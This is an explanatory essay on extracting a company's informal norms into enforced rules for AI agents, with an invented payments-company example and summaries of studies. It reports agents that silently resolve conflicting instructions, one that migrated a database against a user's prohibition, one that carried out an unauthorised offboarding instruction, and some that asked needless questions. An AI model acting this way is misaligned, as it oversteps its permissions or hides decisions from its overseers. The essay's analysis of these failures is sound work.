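In a simplified form, the logic accepts a conclusion if a rule supports it, that rule's conditions hold, and every opposing rule either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger supporting rule. The reasoning goes as follows:

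1. Queries are hanging and close is under way, so both rules apply.
2. r1 supports a restart, but r2 opposes it and nothing makes r1 stronger. The logic can't conclude that the agent must restart.
3. For the same reason, it can't conclude that the agent must not restart.
4. Someone adds r2 > r1, meaning that r2 is stronger. The logic now concludes that the agent must not restart.
5. Close ends. r2 no longer applies, so the logic concludes that the agent must restart.

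The logic yields no conclusion either way until someone supplies a priority. This is useful for a program that constrains an agent, because the program can detect the deadlock and ask for help.

The three maxims are possible reasons for giving one rule priority over the other. The runbook behind r1 is from 2023 and the postmortem behind r2 is from 2024, so the later date favours r2. Specificity also favours r2, which covers hanging queries only during close, while r1 covers them at any time. But formal authority favours r1, because the runbook is the company's approved procedure and the postmortem only describes an incident.

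Adding both r2 > r1 and r1 > r2 would make matters worse, because each rule would defeat the other and the logic would imply that the agent both must and must not restart. The company therefore has to rank the maxims. Of the six possible orders, the two that put authority first favour the runbook and the other four favour the postmortem.

Lawyers usually put authority first, since otherwise a town council could override a national law by passing a newer one. That reason is weaker inside a company, where the same engineers may write both the runbook and the postmortem. The other maxims have weaknesses here too. If someone reviewed the runbook in 2025 and kept the line about restarts, the runbook arguably contains the later decision. If the postmortem supports a ban on all restarts during close, including routine ones, the two rules overlap, but neither is strictly more specific.

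The company could get an answer by ranking the three maxims, but it might not be a good one. None of them accounts for what happens if the database stays down, so someone who understands both dangers has to decide this case.

### What agents do with contradictory instructions

Language models are often good at recognising a contradiction when asked to look for one. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added conflicting requirements to writing tasks, such as that an email have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Asked whether the instructions conflicted, DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 of 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%.

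The models were much less likely to mention a conflict while doing the task. With one or two conflicts in the instructions, GPT-4o responded without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36%, and in the other 9% it pointed out the conflict and resolved it without asking.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in five small and medium-sized models given two opposing personas, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. The models mentioned the conflict in 96% of responses when asked about it directly, but half of their responses to ordinary tasks did not mention it. Conflicting personas are less clear-cut than conflicting rules, since an adviser can reasonably weigh both attitudes.

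Agents that use tools may disclose conflicts even less often. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave three open-weight models a stored note about the user and a written procedure that contradicted it. In one test, the note described deployments to an old server address and the procedure required a new one. The model didn't disclose the conflict in 89% of 1,383 runs, and it stopped to ask in only 5.9%. However, Pandey appears to have scored each model's first response, which was often a tool call without any text. An agent in ordinary use could still report the conflict later, but only after it had acted.

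The position of conflicting instructions can affect which one a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models that followed one of them chose the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, they chose the first only 23% to 63% of the time. ConInstruct found the opposite pattern within a single message, with models more likely to follow the later requirement. The studies used different models and tasks, so a company can't rely on either pattern, but both suggest that rearranging an instruction file could change which rule an agent follows.

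Ranking the instructions helps, but not reliably. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled instructions with up to 12 levels of priority and told models to follow the higher one in any conflict. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly. A task counted as correct only if the model followed every instruction that wasn't overridden, so some failures had nothing to do with conflicts. But when the number of those instructions was held constant, accuracy was 7 to 24 percentage points lower with many conflicts than with none.

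A general priority rule can also have unintended effects. In Pandey's tests, when a procedure required an action that the user had forbidden, such as migrating a database without approval, GPT-OSS-20B performed it in 28% of cases. After Pandey added a sentence giving procedures priority over user notes, the rate rose to 90%, even though the sentence didn't mention safety or permissions.

An agent may also abandon a standing policy when it comes across a new instruction while working. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), GPT-5.5 received a plausible but unauthorised instruction to process an employee's departure. In every trial the researchers examined, it revoked the employee's access, requested the final pay and announced the departure to colleagues.

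### Contradictory documents

Agents that search for information also encounter contradictory evidence. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites research in which searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even though the questions were unambiguous. It also cites a study in which leading models often ignored such contradictions and answered too confidently.

Contradictory sources may do little harm when the outdated ones are clearly labeled. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E et al., 2026), coding agents read a company's documents and built a customer-support agent from them. Adding old drafts and archived pages that contradicted the current rules didn't make the support agents less accurate, but the collection was small enough for the coding agents to read in full, and the outdated pages had dates or labels.

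In a larger collection of more than 10,000 documents, outdated rules did more harm. When the support agent had every rule it needed for a ticket, its success rate fell from about 70% to 33% if it also had six or more outdated versions. Rules that change often may also govern harder tickets, so the old versions may not explain the whole difference. Devanathan and colleagues warn that unmarked contradictions are harder to resolve. The payments company's runbook and postmortem contradict each other in this way, since neither is a draft or an archived copy.

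### Blocking, following the stricter rule, or asking

An agent that notices a conflict can stop the task, continue under the stricter rule, or ask someone with the authority to decide.

Pandey recommends following the stricter rule when one source forbids an irreversible action and another requires it, because people can usually recover from a delay. This makes sense for deleting a database, but in some conflicts neither rule is stricter, such as when one requires a restart within five minutes and the other requires a 15-minute wait for finance.

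Some systems favour prohibitions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) resolves conflicts first by each policy's assigned priority. If the priorities are equal, denying an action beats requiring approval, which beats allowing it. Specificity comes third and policy version last. A specific permission therefore loses to a general ban of equal priority. An exception such as "the engineer on duty may restart during close if payments are failing" would have no effect unless someone gave it a higher priority than the ban.

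A restart during an outage shows how much harm the stricter rule can do. In this invented case, the primary stops responding at 2 a.m. during month-end close, when customers normally make 40 payments a minute. A restart would take two minutes and force finance to rerun a report for an hour. The agent follows the ban, and the database stays down until an engineer arrives at 6 a.m.:

240 minutes × 40 payments = 9,600 payments prevented

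Some customers will try again later, but others won't. Stopping work on the task would have the same result, since it also leaves the database down.

| Response | Suitable when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop work | Waiting costs little | The system is already failing |
| Follow the stricter rule | The forbidden action is hard to undo | The forbidden action is the repair |
| Escalate | Someone can answer in time | Nobody is available, or the agent asks so often that people stop reading |

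Escalation seems best for the payments company, but agents aren't good at knowing when to ask. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on conflicts that the available information can't resolve, and identifies asking for clarification as their main weakness. A prompt can make them ask more often, but perhaps too often. In ConInstruct, GPT-4o prompted to check for conflicts asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions that had one, but also on 40% of those that had none. Xu and Wu couldn't test whether their sentence asking coding agents to list conflicts causes similar false alarms, because every project in their study contained conflicts.

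Unnecessary questions cause problems too. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 delayed a harmless action to ask for a customer's account number when it already had the order number it needed. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a cautious approach to ambiguous policies helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

A company can reduce the harm from waiting by setting a time limit and a default. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent ask a question with a fixed set of answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. The payments company's agent could call the engineer on duty, wait five minutes, then restart the primary and message finance. In the invented outage, the wait would prevent about 200 payments instead of 9,600. For an irreversible action such as deleting data, the default should be to do nothing. Someone responsible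 for both rules should choose the default in advance so that the agent doesn't choose between them.

In CHAP, an agent can also decline to act and record "policy_conflict" as the reason, which shows the company where its policies need work. Once the engineer has decided about restarts during close, someone should add the decision to the runbook as an exception, with its date and the approver's name. Otherwise the agent will have to call an engineer about the same conflict the next time queries hang during close.

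## Testing a rule set and having people review it

The payments company has now turned the duty to tell finance, which it found in a ticket log, into a gate that blocks restarts. Many of its other norms will be lost before they reach that stage. The invented figures below illustrate how the losses add up.

| Stage | Share that survives | Real norms left |
|---|---|---|
| Norms that people at the company follow | | 100 |
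| Norms that left a trace in text | 60% | 60 |
| Norms that the method extracts | 70% | 42 |
| Norms that engineers can write as checks | 80% | 34 |

The method also returns wrong rules. At RepoNorm's precision of 86%, the 42 correct rules are among about 49 returned, so seven are wrong. If engineers can turn 80% of the wrong rules into checks, as with the correct ones, the gate will enforce 34 real norms and five or six false ones.

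A reviewer who checks all 49 extracted rules and finds 42 correct learns that precision is 86%, but learns nothing about the company's other 58 norms. The extractor overlooked 18 of these, and the other 40 left no trace in the text. Precision would be the same if the company had 5,000 norms. Removing the seven incorrect rules would raise precision to 100% without recovering any of the missing norms. Even an extractor that overlooked nothing would find only 60 of the company's 100 norms.

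Measured recall can hide the same gap. He and colleagues based RepoNorm's 160 reference norms on each project's documentation, configuration, code and tests. A norm that left no trace in these sources was unlikely to be included, so RepoNorm's low coverage is a share of the norms that could be found there.

### A test plan

A company can test rules much as it tests software, using cases where it already knows the right answer.

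| Kind of test | Example | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out incident | Replay the 2024 restart against rules from earlier documents | A violation that the rules miss |
| Permitted action | Restart on an ordinary day, after a message to finance | A false block |
| Altered rule | Delete the duty to tell finance; some test should now fail | A gap in the tests |
| Harmless rewrite | Reword the duty without changing its meaning; every test should still pass | Tests that depend on wording |

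When a rule set is tested on a held-out incident, the extractor should see only documents as they stood before the incident. People edit runbooks and discuss the lesson in tickets afterward, so hiding only the postmortem leaves the answer in other documents. For the 2024 restart, the extractor should get the 2023 runbook and the tickets from before the restart. It might learn from the tickets that someone has to tell finance, but neither source mentions a lagging replica, so its rules might not have stopped the company from losing six minutes of payments.

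Few companies have enough incidents to measure precisely what share a rule set would stop. Even if the rules stop all 20 held-out incidents, they may miss as many as 14% of similar ones, since a rule set with that miss rate would still stop all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Permitted actions for testing can come from replays of past transcripts, plus rare cases that the transcripts lack, such as an emergency restart. He et al. tested the checks in their benchmark on 114 code changes that followed the norms and 341 that each broke one. The checks raised no false alarms in 1,010 comparisons and caught 302 of the violations. The 39 misses all involved misleading documentation, because the checks tested whether a programmer had changed the documentation, not whether the new text was true.

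Altering rules on purpose is a form of mutation testing, in which programmers introduce small faults to see whether their tests detect them. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 altered versions of ten workflows in which several agents cooperate. The baseline test suites detected removed restrictions least often, at rates of 19% to 28%. Presumably, a missing prohibition changes nothing until an agent tries the forbidden action. Each prohibition therefore needs at least one test that attempts to break it.

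Even a good score depends on which faults the testers thought of. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes tests for software that submits agents' actions to a policy for a decision. The tests caught every fault in the researchers' own catalogue that could have any effect. When the researchers altered the source code more freely, the tests missed 14 of 29 changes to one component and 10 of 31 to another, though some of these may have been harmless. The tests would also have missed the loss of the field that records whose authority an agent is acting on.

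Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that if every faulty rule in a test is an edited one, a judge can score well just by detecting edits. To prevent this, about a third of their 3,234 test cases are rewrites that keep the meaning, for example by adding a condition that is always true.

A test should measure missed violations and false blocks separately. In the earlier example of 5,000 legitimate actions and 5 violations a day, a gate that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time even though it misses every violation.

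### What synthetic benchmarks leave out

Many extraction experiments use documents that researchers wrote for the purpose. This gives the researchers an answer key, but it removes the largest loss in the invented company, which was norms that left no trace in the documents. In SAP's test of organizational memory, the documents contained all 11 purchasing rules by design. A real collection also has undated pages, several versions of the same procedure, and tickets that only the two people who wrote them can understand.

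A company can plant a few invented rules in a copy of its real documents and count how many the extractor finds. This tests extraction from realistically cluttered text, although planted rules are probably clearer than real ones. The method can't test whether the extractor finds norms that nobody wrote down.

### How well people catch wrong rules

The usual safeguard is to have people approve each rule. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules guaranteed that a simulated player would win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They tended to say that the rules guaranteed a win, and usually failed to notice when the rules allowed the player to lose. They preferred English translations of the formulas, but were no more accurate with them. People who knew formal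 methods did better, but were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Most of these participants were members of the public, and the rules described movement over time. An engineer reading one short rule about a familiar database should do better, but experts can also miss simple gaps. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification, labelled "strong" by expert reviewers, for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every result to be in both lists but didn't require the results to include every shared element, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

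Review can also make a good list worse. In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues studied students who checked lists of proposed links between a program's requirements and its tests. Students given the least accurate lists greatly improved them, but those given the most accurate lists almost always made them less accurate.

The invented company could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of the seven wrong rules and 10% of the 42 correct ones. That removes about four of each. Precision rises from 86% to 93%, but the company is left with 38 correct rules instead of 42. It should therefore keep rejected rules on file, with the reviewer's reasons, so that someone can restore the correct ones.

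### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study of this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

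*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and several of the nine studies used online workers with little reason to be careful. However, the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, so expertise may not protect a company's reviewers from this bias.

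*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag. A reviewer makes the first kind of error by approving one of the seven wrong rules, and the second by overlooking the 58 missing norms. Errors of omission are very easy to make on a screen that shows 49 rules with an "Approve" button next to each one.

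The same paper cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. An engineer could read a postmortem and write down the rules it implies before opening the extracted list. This is slow, so it may be practical only for a sample of documents, but few other forms of review can reveal missing rules.

### Sources, paraphrases and test cases

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Companies can make rules easier to check in three ways.

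**Provenance** links each rule to its source passage, so a reviewer can compare the two instead of relying on memory. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced such links for a product that turns company documents into formal rules. The links help reviewers catch misreadings, such as an inverted condition. But they may also lead a reviewer to check only whether the passage supports the rule, and not whether the passage is still true.

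**A paraphrase** turns the formal rule back into ordinary language, as Habib and colleagues' template did. In Amster and colleagues' tool, the model that writes the paraphrase isn't given the original requirement, so it can't just repeat the intended meaning. A second model then compares the paraphrase with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list. In the paraphrase, the result contained everything except the last element, which exposed the mistake.

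Amster and colleagues averaged the share of correct specifications the tool accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. Across four formal languages, this average was 88% to 93%, compared with 83% to 89% for a single model call that received both texts and the same guidance. Most of the gain came from accepting more correct specifications. In three of the four languages, the tool caught fewer faulty ones than the single call did, with the largest drop in Lean (from 95.9% to 88.4%). The test also had models compare texts, whereas participants in Siu and colleagues' study had to work out what the rules would allow, and plain English didn't help them do that.

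Paraphrases can also miss differences in scope. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), a person reviewed 50 pairs of test questions that a model had marked as equivalent and found that two differed in scope. An expert in the same study found that five of 30 edits to a specification introduced incorrect claims, so a corrected rule needs another review.

**Concrete test cases** are the review method best supported by experiments with people. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool that starts with several candidate rules. It finds cases where the candidates give different results, asks the user to accept or reject each case, and eliminates candidates that conflict with the answers. The researchers tested it on access-control policies with 50 online participants in each condition.

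| Policy | Chose by reading the policies | Judged cases, policies visible | Judged cases, policies hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The table shows the share of participants who ended with the correct policy. The improvement was significant for accounting, and for grades when the policies were visible, but not for servers and firewalls. Participants who judged cases were also two to four times as likely to eliminate every candidate policy. For a gate, this is a better failure than a slightly wrong policy, which may go into use, because an empty result prompts someone to look again. The policies were textbook examples, and real ones can cover hundreds of roles.

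Lahiri reports a similar result from a study of 15 professional developers. When they approved or rejected test cases for AI-written code, they evaluated 84% of the code correctly, up from 40%.

The tools chose the cases in both studies. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) instead required people to construct their own examples before judging a set of formal rules. These people were 66% to 67% accurate, which was not significantly better than the 62% for people who didn't have to construct examples. Someone who misunderstands a rule may well construct examples that fit the misunderstanding.

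The sentence about telling finance "except at night, unless month-end close is under way" has a strict and a looser reading, and a well-chosen case can settle which is meant. Both readings give the same result for a restart on an ordinary night, so asking about one would not help. A daytime restart during close is a better case because the results differ, and a finance manager can say, without reading any rule, whether finance should be told.

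### What only people can supply

To recover the 40 norms that left no trace, someone has to talk to the people who follow them, since better review won't find them. "What are your unwritten rules?" is a poor opening question, because people seldom think of their habits as rules.

In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues described in 1989, an interviewer asks an experienced person, such as a fire commander, to recall a difficult incident in which their judgement mattered. They go over the incident several times, first to establish the order of events and then to explore what the person noticed at each decision, what they were trying to achieve and what else they considered. The interviewer also asks how the decision would have changed if the facts had been different.

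These hypothetical questions are useful for finding the parts of a rule that documents tend to omit. An interviewer can ask "What would you have done if finance hadn't answered?" to find an exception, or "What would have made you wait?" to find a condition. However, interviews take hours of an expert's time, and memory and hindsight can alter the expert's account.

For software teams, *Encoding Team Standards* (Garg, 2026) recommends interviewing senior engineers before writing instructions for AI tools. The questions include which conventions they correct most often in generated code and what makes them reject a change immediately. On one project, the interviews revealed that two senior engineers had different thresholds for calling a security concern "critical". Nobody had noticed because they reviewed different changes. An extractor that combined their comments might have produced a single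 rule that neither engineer followed. Garg reports personal experience without measurements, but the questions are easy to try.

Interviews can also give a rough estimate of how many norms are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose the interviews produce 30 real norms, 21 of which are among the 42 that the company had already extracted:

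estimated total = 42 × 30 / 21 = 60

The true total in the invented company is 100. The estimate is too low because it assumes the two lists are independent, but a memorable incident is likely to leave both a document and a story. A company should treat the result as a minimum.

### Who may change a rule

If a program extracts rules from a wiki page every night and a gate enforces them, the page is no longer just advice to colleagues. Anyone who can edit it can change what agents may do. Someone tidying up might delete "tell finance first" because it seems obvious, and by morning the gate would no longer require it. An attacker with one employee's password, or an agent with permission to edit the wiki, could delete it on purpose.

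Good advice about documentation can make this worse. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP02 Establish operational knowledge management systems* recommends letting team members update operational knowledge "without heavy process overhead", with an audit every quarter. That works for pages that people read with some judgement, but if constraints were managed the same way, a bad one could stay in force for three months. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Automated Reasoning Safety Policy Tampering* instead recommends limiting changes to AWS's formal rule policies to a small set of administrative roles and using an approval process.

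A company can let people edit a source and still keep its constraints stable if edits don't change the constraints directly. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes an editable draft and fixed, numbered versions. A guardrail that uses a numbered version stays the same while people work on the draft. Garg similarly keeps team instructions in the code repository, where colleagues review each change before it takes effect.

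At the payments company, an edit to the wiki would then create a candidate rule and notify the rule's owner. The engineer in charge of payments operations could approve clearer wording for the duty to tell finance, but finance should have to agree before anyone removes the duty. An agent should never be able to approve changes to its own constraints.

### Did the workers agree to this?

The operators who wrote to finance may have been doing colleagues a favour. Nobody told them that a program would read their tickets and turn the favour into a requirement. Informal practice also works partly because people can make exceptions when they're busy or the other person won't mind, and an enforced check removes that freedom.

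One reply is that the rule constrains only the agent, so the operators can carry on as before. Without the rule, the agent would restart the database unannounced and cause problems for the finance team. Companies have also long turned good habits into procedures, usually without asking employees to vote on them.

This reply is convincing only if the rule applies to the agent alone, because a check inside the database would block people too. Managers can also start measuring operators against a list of what good operators do, even if the company wrote it for another purpose. In Germany, works councils have a legal say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a program that mines ticket logs could plausibly count as one. Employees who expect their tickets to become rules may also write less in them, leaving the extractor with even fewer traces.

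The company can apply the check only to the agent's account, promise not to use the extracted rules in appraisals, and show operators any rule that comes from their records before approving it. It also needs their review because they know best whether the message to finance was required or a courtesy.
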